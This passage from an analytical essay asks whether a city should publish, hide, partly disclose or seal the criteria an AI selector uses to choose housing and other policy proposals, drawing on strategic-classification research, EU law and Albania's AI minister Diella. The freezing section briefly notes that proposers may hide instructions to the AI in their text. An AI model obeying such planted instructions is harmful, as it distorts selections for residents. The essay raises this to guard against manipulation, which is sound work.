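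Changing the criteria makes old decisions less useful to proposers, especially if the city also publishes those decisions late. But proposers don't forget the old rules at once. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model this in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, where people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Suppose a rent subsidy would have passed under last year's rules but not under those of either of the two years before. Proposers who give each year half as much weight as the year after it would put the subsidy's chance of passing at 57%. Those with longer memories, who give each year nine-tenths as much weight as the year after it, would put it at 37%.

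This confusion causes a decision-maker to make more mistakes while it is still looking for the right rule. In some of the cases that Shao and colleagues analyse, people with the longer memory cause it to make on the order of ten times as many mistakes as it would with a published rule. A decision-maker that already has the right rule and keeps it makes no mistakes.

A city that changes good criteria only to hide them also chooses worse policies. If 2/3 is the right weight on new homes, the third round's winner is worth 6 and the loser 5.67. If the city lowers the weight to 0.5 to mislead observers, their scores become 5 and 5.5, and the city builds the worse plan.

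## Deciding whether to hide the criteria

Even if hidden criteria eventually come out, a few rounds of secrecy could be worth having if they led to better policies. Whether they do depends on how proposers behave when they have to guess. A city that is about to choose among housing plans has four main options:

- *Full publication*: the city publishes the criteria and weights it would use if every proposer were honest.
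- *Partial publication*: it makes true but incomplete statements about them, such as which criteria count most.
- *Secrecy*: it publishes only the call for policies and the results.
- *Publishing a manipulation-robust rule*: it adjusts the criteria and weights to allow for how proposers will respond, then publishes the adjusted version.

### A rule that allows for the response

Most work on this choice starts from the model of strategic classification that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. The decision-maker moves first and commits to a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Each person sees the rule and may then change their features at a cost. As Ghalme and colleagues write the model, someone with features x picks the features u that maximize

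f(u) − c(x, u)

where f(u) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, u) is the cost of changing x into u. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change only if they can get accepted for less than 2, and they make the cheapest change that works. The decision-maker knows these costs and looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

Suppose a city rates the evidence for each of 1,000 housing plans from 0 to 100, and every plan that reaches a pass mark goes into the draw. The honest ratings are spread evenly over that range, and a plan is sound if its honest rating is at least 50. Passing is valuable enough that a proposer would pad a plan to raise its rating by up to 20 points, even though padding doesn't improve the plan.

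If the city publishes a pass mark of 50, the proposers of the 200 plans rated from 30 to 50 pad them and pass. If it publishes a mark of 70, the 200 sound plans rated from 50 to 70 can still reach it with padding but no unsound plan can, so the city makes no mistakes. However, the proposers of those 200 plans have to add 10 points of padding on average.

The mark of 70 is a simple manipulation-robust rule, but it works so well only because everyone can pad by the same amount. If some developers could add 40 points, no single mark would separate the sound plans from the unsound ones. Rules with many features are also harder to find. According to Podimata, Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is the cost of the new features minus the cost of the old ones. They also showed that more general costs can make a good rule impossible to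 learn.

### How hiding a good rule can spoil it

The city might publish nothing and hope that the mark of 70 works at least as well. The outcome then depends on the mark proposers expect.

| Pass mark | Mark that proposers expect | Unsound plans that pass | Sound plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, published | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| 70, published | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 70, hidden | 65 | 0 | 200 |
| 70, hidden | 75 | 0 | 50 |
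| 50, hidden | No idea, so nobody pads | 0 | 0 |
| 50, hidden | 55 | 150 | 0 |

If proposers expect a mark of 65 when it is 70, those with sound plans rated below 65 pad them only to 65, and those with plans rated between 65 and 70 see no need to pad, so all 200 fail. If proposers expect 75, those with plans rated from 50 to 55 think the mark is out of reach and don't try.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the change in the error rate when a decision-maker hides a rule instead of publishing it. For the mark of 70, it is 20 percentage points if proposers expect 65 and 5 points if they expect 75. For the mark of 50, it is negative because hiding that mark reduces errors.

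Hiding the two marks has different effects because it excludes different plans. Ghalme and colleagues prove that in their model, secrecy changes outcomes only by turning acceptances into rejections. Hiding the mark of 50 keeps out unsound plans that would have passed by padding, while hiding the mark of 70 keeps out sound plans that needed padding to pass. So a city that has already adjusted its rule for padding may gain little and lose a lot by hiding it.

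They also give a condition under which secrecy always makes decisions worse. Suppose the published rule misjudges 4% of plans. Hiding the rule can correct at most that 4%, so if secrecy changes the outcome for more than 8% of plans, more than half of the changes must be new mistakes. In general, the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of changed outcomes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can also do harm below that level, depending on which plans it affects.

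In one of Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, which used a single feature that followed a bell curve, hiding a robust rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions. After 100 decisions, the applicants' estimates of the rule were nearly right, but the increase was still about 30 points. With the Prosper loan data, the increase was about 9 points at first and about 4 points after 4,096 decisions. These simulated applicants treated their estimates as exact. Real proposers who doubted their estimates might pad a little extra to be safe, and some sound plans that would otherwise be rejected would then be accepted.

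A city that hides its rule no longer knows what proposers are responding to. Ghalme and colleagues show that if a decision-maker could predict what people would believe, it could design a rule for those beliefs much as it would for a published rule. A city could survey proposers about what they think the selector rewards, but their beliefs would probably change after every round.

Hiding the rule also makes it harder for a city to learn from its mistakes, because a proposer whose plan can't pass may rewrite it in the false hope that it will. The city then sees only the rewritten version, and if 30 different plans could all be rewritten into the same document, it can't tell which of them it has rejected. If the rule were public, the proposer would have no reason to alter the plan, so the city would see the original.

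This problem adds to the confusion caused by proposers' memories of old rules. When Shao and colleagues allow for both, they find that for a decision-maker still looking for the right rule, hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case bound on mistakes by k/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here k is the largest number of originals that could end up looking the same, and γ is the weight on each past rule relative to the one after it. For the proposers with longer memories, γ was 0.9, so with k = 30 the factor is 300. The paper proves that k and 1/(1 − γ) are each unavoidable under some conditions, but not that a decision-maker would ever face their product.

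The result probably overstates the harm to a city, because it assumes that someone arranges the cases to cause as many mistakes as possible. But it also assumes that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision. A city never finds out how its rejected policies would have turned out, so it would have trouble learning under either approach.

### Telling proposers part of the rule

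A city can tell proposers enough to help those with sound plans but not enough to help the others. Cohen and colleagues show that this can give more accurate decisions than publishing everything, even if the decision-maker has chosen the best rule for full publication.

For example, suppose a selector rejects any housing plan that lacks a maintenance budget. Proposers know only that the required document is one of four, which they think are equally likely: a maintenance budget, a financing plan, a construction timetable or a survey of tenants. Passing is worth 100 days of work to each proposer. A charity with a sound plan needs 30 days to write each document. A developer with an unsound plan needs 70, because each document has to disguise the plan's problems.

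- If the city reveals nothing, one document gives a 25% chance of passing, worth 25 days. This is too little even for the charity, and writing all four documents would cost it 120 days. Both plans fail.
- If the city says that the required document is a financial one, only the budget and the financing plan remain. The charity can write both for 60 days and be sure of passing. The developer would need 140 days for both, or 70 days for a 50% chance. Only the sound plan passes.
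- If the city names the maintenance budget, the developer writes it for 70 days. Both plans pass.

Partial publication works here because the charity can meet the requirement more easily than the developer. If it were equally easy for both, no statement could help one without helping the other. A writing tool that produced a convincing budget in an hour would also remove the charity's advantage, because both proposers could then easily produce all four documents.

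The city also has to know what proposers already believe. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best partial disclosure is computationally intractable in general, even when a single number describes how qualified each person is. They find efficient methods for when people consider every possible rule equally likely, but a city's proposers probably don't, since they have read the call and may have entered before.

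### When secrecy makes proposers hedge

Hiding the criteria can lead proposers to work on everything that might count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, and the worker privately knows which is easier for them. The worker can concentrate on the easier task if the pay formula is published, but neglecting either task becomes risky if they don't know how much each will count.

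The same thing could happen with housing plans. Suppose a proposer has 20 days to work on affordability and fire safety, and each day adds 1.1 points for affordability or 1 point for safety. If the published score is the average of the two, spending every day on affordability gives the highest possible score, 11 points, but the plan neglects safety. Now suppose the selector will count only one criterion and the city keeps secret which one. Spending every day on affordability gives either 22 points or nothing, while dividing the time so that both criteria score equally guarantees about 10.5 points. A cautious proposer would give up half a point on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

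Ederer and colleagues find that opacity is more attractive to the employer when:

- the employer needs both tasks done, so that more of one cannot make up for too little of the other;
- the worker only slightly prefers one task;
- the worker is strongly averse to risk;
- errors in measuring the two tasks are small, or tend to go in the same direction.

Housing easily meets the requirement that both tasks be needed, since building affordable flats that are unsafe in a fire is not good policy. A strong preference for one criterion is more of a problem. If each day of work added 3 points for affordability, working only on affordability would give 30 points on average and hedging would give 15, so many specialists would take the gamble.

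The assumption that proposers are averse to risk is even less reliable in a competition. If a plan needed 15 points to reach the top tenth, a proposer who hedged would score 10.5 points and miss the cut, while one who gambled would have an even chance of making it. A small q therefore encourages gambling. If a larger q lowered the cut to 10 points, hedging would guarantee a place in the draw.

Hedging also requires proposers to be unsure which criterion will count. If most of them believe that an AI favours analysis, they will skew their proposals towards it, and hiding the criteria will not correct that belief.

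### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

A city can also discourage padding by giving less weight to the features that proposers can pad. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows that a decision-maker should commit to using such features less than the data seem to justify.

Suppose a city divides a fund among neighbourhood projects in proportion to their estimated benefit, which it calculates as b times the benefit the proposer forecasts. Measure everything as a difference from the average. True benefits have a variance of 1. Each forecast is the true benefit plus padding, and the padding equals b times the proposer's skill at it, because a forecast that counts for more is more worth padding. Skill has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to true benefit. The average squared error of the city's estimates is then

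(1 − b)² + 2b⁴

The first part comes from ignoring some of the real differences between projects, and the second from paying for padding.

| How the city sets the weight | b | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| As if forecasts were honest | 1 | 2.00 |
| Refits it to each year's forecasts until it stops changing | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Ignores forecasts | 0 | 1.00 |

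Some proposers are better at padding than others, which makes it hard for the city to tell whether a proposal looks strong because the project is good or because the proposer pads well. If everyone padded equally well, the city could subtract the padding.

Refitting gives too high a weight because it treats the current forecasts as fixed. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.59 would make the estimates barely worse for those forecasts, but it would also lead everyone to pad less next time. The city also has to avoid raising the weight after the forecasts arrive. Forecasts made in response to a weight of 0.50 contain less padding, and the best weight for them is 0.67. But if proposers expect the city to raise it, they will pad for the higher weight. Publishing the rule in advance makes it harder for the city to break its commitment.

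Selecting from a menu requires ranking proposals rather than estimating their value, so halving every weight would not change the ranking. The weights have to change relative to each other. If promises are easy to make and signed agreements are hard to fake, the selector should give the agreements more weight than it would based on a study of honest proposals.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe the usual industry approach as keeping a rule secret and periodically refitting it. In a simulation in their revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the refitted rule kept alternating between relying heavily on an easily faked feature and nearly ignoring it, without ever converging. Each version had a squared error between about 0.25 and 2 on the data used to fit it, but more than 1,000 once people responded to it. A robust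 rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded. The researchers chose the numbers to show a large effect, so the simulation shows that refitting can fail badly but isn't evidence that it usually does.

### Testing hidden and published rules in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested robust rules on real people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use, such as the number of calls they made and texts they received. The app imitated Kenyan lending apps that use similar data to set loan amounts.

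In the first part of the experiment, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything, and in others the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People could change the number of texts they sent much more easily than the number of calls they made, and outgoing calls more easily than incoming ones. A participant at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate their behaviour found it about twice as easy as one at the 10th percentile. This kind of difference in skill causes problems in Frankel and Kartik's model.

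In the second part, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic and one of four treatments. The app guessed using either an ordinary rule fitted to behaviour without incentives or a robust rule that accounted for manipulation. The researchers either kept the rule secret or showed participants the formula and a calculator to work out their earnings.

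The robust income rule still rewarded outgoing calls, though slightly less than the ordinary rule. It cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, dropped incoming texts and added evening texts, which were a little harder to manipulate.

The researchers then compared what each rule paid with what it should have paid, given the participant's actual characteristic. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) across all the characteristics:

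| | Rule kept secret | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The published robust rule had an error only 9.3% above that of the secret ordinary rule, so using it avoided 59% of the increase in error from publication. These numbers might change as early as the second week of a real scheme, but they show that a designer can lose much less accuracy by preparing a rule for publication.

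The secret rules were still the most accurate. However, the experiment favoured secrecy, because participants never got a secret rule for a characteristic after seeing the published one, and they had little time to work the rules out. People can study a real lender for longer. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report of a fraudster who spent months studying one lender's decisions using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

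Secrecy didn't stop people from responding either. When participants didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what it rewarded, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when they knew it. Many of these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no change, but they fit the evidence that people act on mistaken beliefs about an algorithm.

The results apply only loosely to a policy menu. The phone data predicted people's characteristics poorly and explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the best rule made large errors. Phone habits are also easy to count, and the researchers could pay people to change them one at a time, whereas a selector that reads whole policies responds to features that nobody has listed.

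For the criteria it can list, a city could similarly pay several consultants to raise an old proposal's rating on one criterion without improving the policy, and record how many hours they needed. A survey would be cheaper but less reliable. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, describes rules built from people's answers to hypothetical questions about manipulation. Their model predicts that, when published, the survey-based income rule would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment and $3.88 for the ordinary one. The survey did not improve a rule that guessed intelligence.

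The city will also miss some ways of faking a criterion. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers a decision-maker who knows only part of what people can do, and shows that for any rule, some weighted sum of the features has at least as good a worst-case guarantee. This supports scoring a short list of criteria with fixed weights instead of letting an AI weigh each document as a whole. But finding the best weights is generally intractable, and a weighted sum could still do worse on average.

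### Choosing for a policy menu

Publishing the criteria in full, without adjustment, is reasonable when proposers can raise their scores only by improving their policies. Proposers then know where to put their effort, and the city benefits from the improvements. Few criteria meet this standard completely, and the Kenyan results suggest that publishing an ordinary rule can be harmful when its criteria fall short.

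Secrecy makes the most sense for a single call that proposers haven't seen before, such as an emergency request for temporary housing, if they can't test drafts on a similar model. The city should then apply the same rule it would use for honest proposals. Adding a safety margin for padding, as with the mark of 70, would exclude sound plans whose proposers didn't know they had to pad. A wide draw would also give cautious proposers more reason to cover every criterion.

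Partial publication suits a requirement that honest proposers can meet easily and others can't. A city could announce that it will check every plan's costs against outside evidence without saying which costs it checks most closely. A charity with real quotes from builders would attach them all, while a developer with invented figures would have to find evidence for every one.

For a competition that runs every year, or a selector that many cities share, the best choice is probably to publish a rule that resists manipulation. Proposers would eventually learn much of a secret rule anyway, and those who could pay to study it would learn it first. The published rule would need some criteria that are hard to fake, such as a builder's binding quote or the owner's signed consent to use a site. If every criterion depends on text that a language model can produce in minutes, changing the weights won't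 help much.

The city can publish the criteria, the weights and a few scored examples, which would still show a charity what a good plan needs, while keeping the selector itself private. In Kenya, the calculator only applied a short formula that participants could already see. A calculator for an AI selector would let proposers test drafts without limit. This is a risk because a robust rule protects only against the manipulation its designers allowed for.

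## Deciding what the public must be told

Suppose the city chooses a housing plan that replaces a block of 60 flats with 300 new ones. A tenant of the old block has a claim to know why the city chose this plan over one that kept her home. If the city answers that new homes counted for twice as much as keeping tenants in place, she learns which judgment went against her. Every consultancy in the region also learns that it can propose demolition next year and still score well. The city can't consider only accuracy when it decides what to publish, because the people bound by a policy may be owed reasons even if those reasons help future proposers tailor their plans to the scoring.

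### Why people are owed reasons

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it and expected everyone to know the principles. A principle that works only while most people are unaware of it fails this condition. *Political Liberalism* (1993) adds the idea of public reason, which is that people who use political power over each other on basic questions should rely on reasons the others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy.

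Rawls had constitutions and basic rights in mind, so his argument doesn't require a city to publish the score of every bus plan. It applies more strongly to a rule that decides who loses their home.

Bernard Williams had a different objection to secrecy. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued that it might be best if a few enlightened people acted on utilitarian reasoning while everyone else followed ordinary morality, unaware of this. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. It divides society into those who know the real justification and those whom they manage. A secret score similarly divides a city into officials who know the criteria and residents who don't. Officials could reply that secrecy gets residents better housing, and they might be right, but residents couldn't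 check this without seeing the criteria.

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) applies public reason to automated decisions. People disagree about the values and standards of evidence that designers build into an algorithm, and Binns argues that those who use it to make decisions should justify its outputs with reasons that everyone subject to them could reasonably accept. On this view, a city justifying a demolition must explain why more homes outweigh the harm to the tenants who have to leave, and citing the plan's score of 92 isn't enough.

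The weight the selector gives to new homes relative to displacement is thus a moral judgment as well as a technical setting. Residents have a stronger claim to know this weight than almost anything else about the selector, but it is also among the most useful facts for a proposer.

### What can stay secret

Tax authorities keep some of their methods secret without much protest. American law lets the Internal Revenue Service withhold the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit if disclosing them would seriously impair enforcement. Examiners hide the questions until students sit the exam. In both cases, only the method of checking is secret. Taxpayers can still read the tax code they must follow, and students can read the syllabus they will be tested on.

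A city could divide its own rules in the same way. If a housing plan makes 30 factual claims, five of them false, and the city checks six at random, it has a 70% chance of catching at least one false claim. A developer who knew which six the city would check could make sure those were true, reducing the chance to zero. Hiding the list doesn't harm residents, because the list has no bearing on what makes a plan good, and the city can publish it after the round.

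This division is harder to make when an AI reads whole documents. The city may publish five weighted criteria while the model also responds to a confident tone or a familiar format, in which case the actual standard for selection would differ from the published one.

People can also consent to some secrecy. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a secret policy can be compatible with democracy if the public can debate whether to keep it secret. A council could openly vote on which checks to hide and for how long. Residents would not know the checks, but unlike the people in Sidgwick's scheme, they would know that the council was hiding something and why.

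Institutions usually justify hiding more than the checks by citing the risk of gaming. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that institutions cite this risk too freely. They find that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. The risk depends on how closely the measured features track what should decide the outcome, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

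If a city awards points for a convincing account of community benefits, for example, it has a reason to keep that secret, because a consultancy can rewrite the account without changing the plan. The city doesn't have that reason to hide points for being near a railway station, since a developer can earn them only by choosing a better site.

The argument is therefore weaker for a policy menu than for many decisions about people, such as lending, where a borrower can't change ten years of past repayments. A proposer can rewrite every sentence of a proposal, and language models have made that much easier since 2019. Even so, a city that wants to keep its criteria secret should have to justify doing so for each one separately.

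### What the law requires

European Union law already settles much of this for public contracts. Under Article 67 of Directive 2014/24/EU, authorities must choose the "most economically advantageous tender". They can judge this by price or cost, and can include quality and environmental or social aspects (Better Regulation, *Article 67 Contract award criteria*). Unless price alone decides, they must state the relative weight of each criterion in the procurement documents, either as an exact figure or as a range that isn't too wide. If they have objective reasons for being unable to give weights, they may instead list the criteria in decreasing order of importance. They must also be able to verify what bidders claim, and must do so when in doubt.

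An AI selector with secret weights would therefore break the rules for an ordinary EU tender. But in *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that an authority need not publish in advance its method for evaluating and ranking bids, provided the method doesn't alter the published criteria or their weights. This resembles the division between a public standard and a secret check. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a language model as such a method, since the authority would have to show that the model applies the published weights.

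A call for policies is usually not a public contract, so the directive would apply only if the city were buying something from the winner. Still, the directive shows that public bodies can run competitions worth large sums while publicly disclosing their weights.

The EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, as RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces it, they can ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has several limits:

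- The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than the systems for critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It doesn't list choosing among policies, so the tenant probably couldn't use Article 86 to ask why the selector favoured demolition. Even where the right applies, "main elements" probably means less than a full set of weights. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. To do that, a person would often need to know what would have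 changed the result.

The right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* places the right in a separate chapter, under remedies. Lawyers could dispute whether anyone can use the right before December 2027, because the postponement also appears to cover the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

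### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025), Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, which Rama promised would then be free of corruption and "perfectly transparent". CADE's *Albania names first AI-generated minister to fight corruption* said these decisions would gradually move away from the ministries. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* gave a more cautious account, in which a human expert would review each recommendation and the system would leave an audit trail.

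A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the procurement agency, said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. An assistant that helps citizens use the government's online services did exist, and in November 2026 its latest version was handling about 20,000 interactions a day, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

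Prosecutors had meanwhile accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that the tenders in question did not include Diella's own development, and ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. The accusations remain unproven, but they matter for the original promise because if an AI decides tenders out of public view, bidders would have to trust the officials who run it instead of those in the ministries.

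Rama changed the promise when he presented a new procurement model in November 2026. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, and that work on the new electronic system was about to begin. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, as Kokonozi (2026) reported on 17 November in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. He said that, contrary to the first idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. Albeu quotes him as expecting losing bidders to want to check every page before they accept that they lost fairly.

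Those losers are also next year's bidders, so a process open enough to convince them will also teach them how to win. How much this matters depends on what the pages contain. Rama said Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers. A firm can't easily reword its tax record, so disclosing that part of the process would help bidders little. But he also said Diella would oversee the evaluation of bids, where the wording of an offer may matter more.

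It is also unclear who would have to give a losing bidder reasons, and a right to reasons is worth little if no one has that duty. Tirana Times (2025) reported that the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. ABC Color reports that nobody ever named a specific person as legally responsible for its decisions, and that the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

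### Whether people can see that the rule is fair

Checking decisions by hand shows whether each one has an acceptable reason. Vitalik Buterin proposes a stricter test of the rule itself. In a 2020 essay, he called a mechanism *credibly neutral* if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025), he applied the test to AI in government and said that a single language model fails it.

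The difference between the two tests shows up in close decisions. Suppose an AI judges 200 tenders in which one large builder and its best rival are about equally good. An unbiased AI should pick the builder about 100 times, but one that slightly prefers the builder's writing style might pick it 120 times. Because the bids were so close, someone who read all 200 files could find a defensible reason for every award. Only the total looks suspicious, since an unbiased judge would pick the builder 120 or more times in only about 3 of every 1,000 such sets of tenders. Even that total wouldn't prove bias, because the builder might be slightly better.

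People could look for such a bias before the first award if the formula were published and the ratings came from public registers. They can't do this by reading the billions of numbers that make up a language model. A quantilizer partly passes Buterin's test, because anyone can watch a fair draw among the top 100 proposals, but they still have to trust the AI that ranked them. Buterin's market of competing models with a human jury avoids the problem, because no single model needs to be neutral.

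### Ways to give partial reasons

Four common compromises let a city tell residents something without publishing everything in advance. They differ in what they give residents and proposers.

| What the city releases | What residents learn | What proposers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its aims, without weights | What the city wants, but not how it settles conflicts between aims | Which subjects to cover |
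| Everything, after the round closes | The full basis of the decision | The full rule, which helps them if the city keeps it |
| Reasons for the winner only | What the chosen plan has in its favour | An example to copy |
| Everything, but only to a sworn auditor | Whether the auditor found the process sound | Almost nothing, unless the auditor leaks |

Aims alone often don't explain a decision. In the earlier example, one housing plan is rated 8 for new homes and 2 for affordability, and the other is rated 6 and 5. The first plan wins only if new homes have a weight of more than 60%. If the city says only that new homes count for more than affordability, the weight could be 55% or 70%, so either plan could win and a resident can't tell whether the city followed its statement. EU procurement law allows weights to be published as a range, but a range of 55% to 70% would also leave the winner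 open.

Publishing everything after the round tells residents much more, and they can still object if the city publishes before the plan takes effect. To show that it didn't adjust the rule to suit a favoured plan, the city could leave a sealed copy of the rule with a notary before it opens the proposals. Publishing afterwards works well for a single call, or for anything the city will change anyway, such as the list of claims it verifies. If the weights stay the same, it keeps them secret for only one round.

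Giving reasons only for the winner is hard when the selector is a quantilizer, because the winning plan qualified for the draw and then won it by chance. Calling it the best plan would mislead people. The council can only tell supporters of other plans in the top 100 that they were unlucky. Supporters of a plan that missed the cut will ask what it lacked, and to answer them the council has to compare it with plans that qualified, which reveals information about the weights. If the first of the two plans above made the cut and the second didn't, saying that extra homes outweighed lower affordability reveals that the weight on homes is at least 60%.

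EU procurement law gives losing bidders some of this comparison anyway. Under Article 55 of the directive, bidders who made a valid bid can ask for the characteristics and relative advantages of the winning bid, although the authority can withhold details if releasing them would harm fair competition.

An AI's reasons also have to be true. A language model's explanation of a score can be persuasive and still have little to do with what produced the score. If the explanation is that a plan qualified because of its fire-safety measures, someone should remove those measures and score the plan again. If the score barely changes, that suggests the explanation is wrong.

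A sworn auditor could run such tests without showing the model to proposers, and could also look for patterns like the builder's 120 wins, which no single file would reveal. But residents would get the auditor's verdict rather than reasons. In Williams's terms, the auditor would join the officials in Government House, who know what the public is not told. The auditor would also have to be independent of the agency that runs the selector, as the accusations against AKSHI illustrate, and would be an obvious target for bribes.

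Letting residents ask the auditor questions would be an improvement. The tenant could ask whether the demolition plan would have qualified if displacement had counted double. From a yes or no, she would learn whether that weight decided the outcome. Proposers would also learn something about the weights, but much less from a few such answers a year than from a full list of the plans that qualified.

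For a competition that runs every year, the city could publish the weights on its main aims in advance, keep secret which claims will be checked until the round closes, and have the auditor test whether the model follows the published weights. The tenant could then see how much her home counted and campaign to change that weight before the next call. Consultancies would see it too, and their ability to exploit it would depend on how easily they could disguise the number of people a proposal displaces.

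## Freezing the menu before the selection rule is known

Freezing a menu means closing it before proposers can respond to the selection rule. If the city published the weights after it stopped accepting proposals, the tenant could see every weight, but this year's consultancies couldn't use them to change their proposals. How much crafting this prevents depends on what proposers knew while they were writing.

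### Three ways to freeze

In a *surprise freeze*, people write proposals for an ordinary committee, and the city decides to use an AI only after the list has closed. In an *announced freeze*, people know that an AI will choose, but the city hasn't written the criteria yet. In a *sealed freeze*, the city has already written and sealed the criteria, and promises to open them after the deadline.

| | Surprise freeze | Announced freeze | Sealed freeze |
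|---|---|---|---|
| January | City invites plans for its planning committee | City says that an AI will choose | City seals the criteria and says that an AI will choose |
| End of March | List closes | List closes | List closes |
| April | City decides to use an AI and writes the criteria | City writes the criteria | City opens the seal |
| May | AI chooses | AI chooses | AI chooses |

A surprise freeze prevents any proposer from tailoring a plan to the AI. Proposers may still have tailored their plans to the committee they expected, and a developer with two plans will still have submitted the more profitable one. The surprise also works only once. If the city had intended to use an AI all along, it would have deceived its proposers, and few of them would believe its next ordinary call for proposals.

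An announced freeze stops proposers from tailoring a plan to particular weights, but many tactics don't require knowing the weights. Proposers can still hide instructions to the AI in the text, submit clones and test drafts on public models. They can also act on general beliefs about AI, as the applicants in Goergen and colleagues' experiments did.

The effort model roughly estimates the difference. The consultancy's plan is worth 44.7 if the consultancy does no crafting, as in a surprise freeze. In an announced freeze, the plan is worth 40 if the consultancy's general beliefs about AI are as useful as its rough idea of the selector was in the first year. The plan is worth only 20 once the consultancy knows the selector well.

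A sealed freeze leaves proposers equally ignorant as long as nobody leaks the criteria. Its advantage over an announced freeze is that it also restricts the city.

### Binding the city as well

In an announced freeze, officials can read the menu before they write the criteria. In the earlier example of two housing plans, the one with more new homes wins only if new homes carry more than 60% of the weight. An official who favours that plan's developer can set the weight at 65% and cite the housing shortage. It would be hard to prove that the official chose the weight to make that plan win.

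Officials can do this more easily when there are more criteria. Suppose the city rates 1,000 plans on five criteria, and the ratings on different criteria are unrelated. On average, about 157 of the plans will have no rival that beats them on all five. For each of those plans, some formula that rewards high ratings on every criterion would rank it first. With two criteria, there would be only seven or eight such plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes this kind of cheating less valuable, because getting a favoured plan into the top 100 gives it only a 1% chance of winning.

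The city can seal the criteria by leaving a copy with a notary or publishing a cryptographic commitment. To make a commitment, it runs the file containing the criteria through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. The city publishes the string in January and the file in April, and anyone can check that they match.

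A short file would be easy to guess. Five weights in whole percentages that add up to 100 allow about 4.6 million combinations, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds to find the one that matches. The city therefore has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Besides the weights, the file must specify the model, its instructions, the fraction q and the treatment of clones, because officials who could still choose any of these could use that choice to favour a plan. It must also fix the number of runs, because a language model may score the same plan differently each time, and an official could otherwise rerun the selector until a favoured plan made the cut. If a company hosts the model and might retire it in February, the city needs its own copy.

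A city could still cheat by publishing several strings and later opening only the file it liked best, so it should publish just one, somewhere it can't edit. It also needs a procedure for handling mistakes in the sealed criteria, such as the excessive weight on average waiting time that put Plan A first in the bus example. Cancelling the round is safer than editing the criteria, because an edit would let officials pick the winner, whereas a cancellation only lets them reject one.

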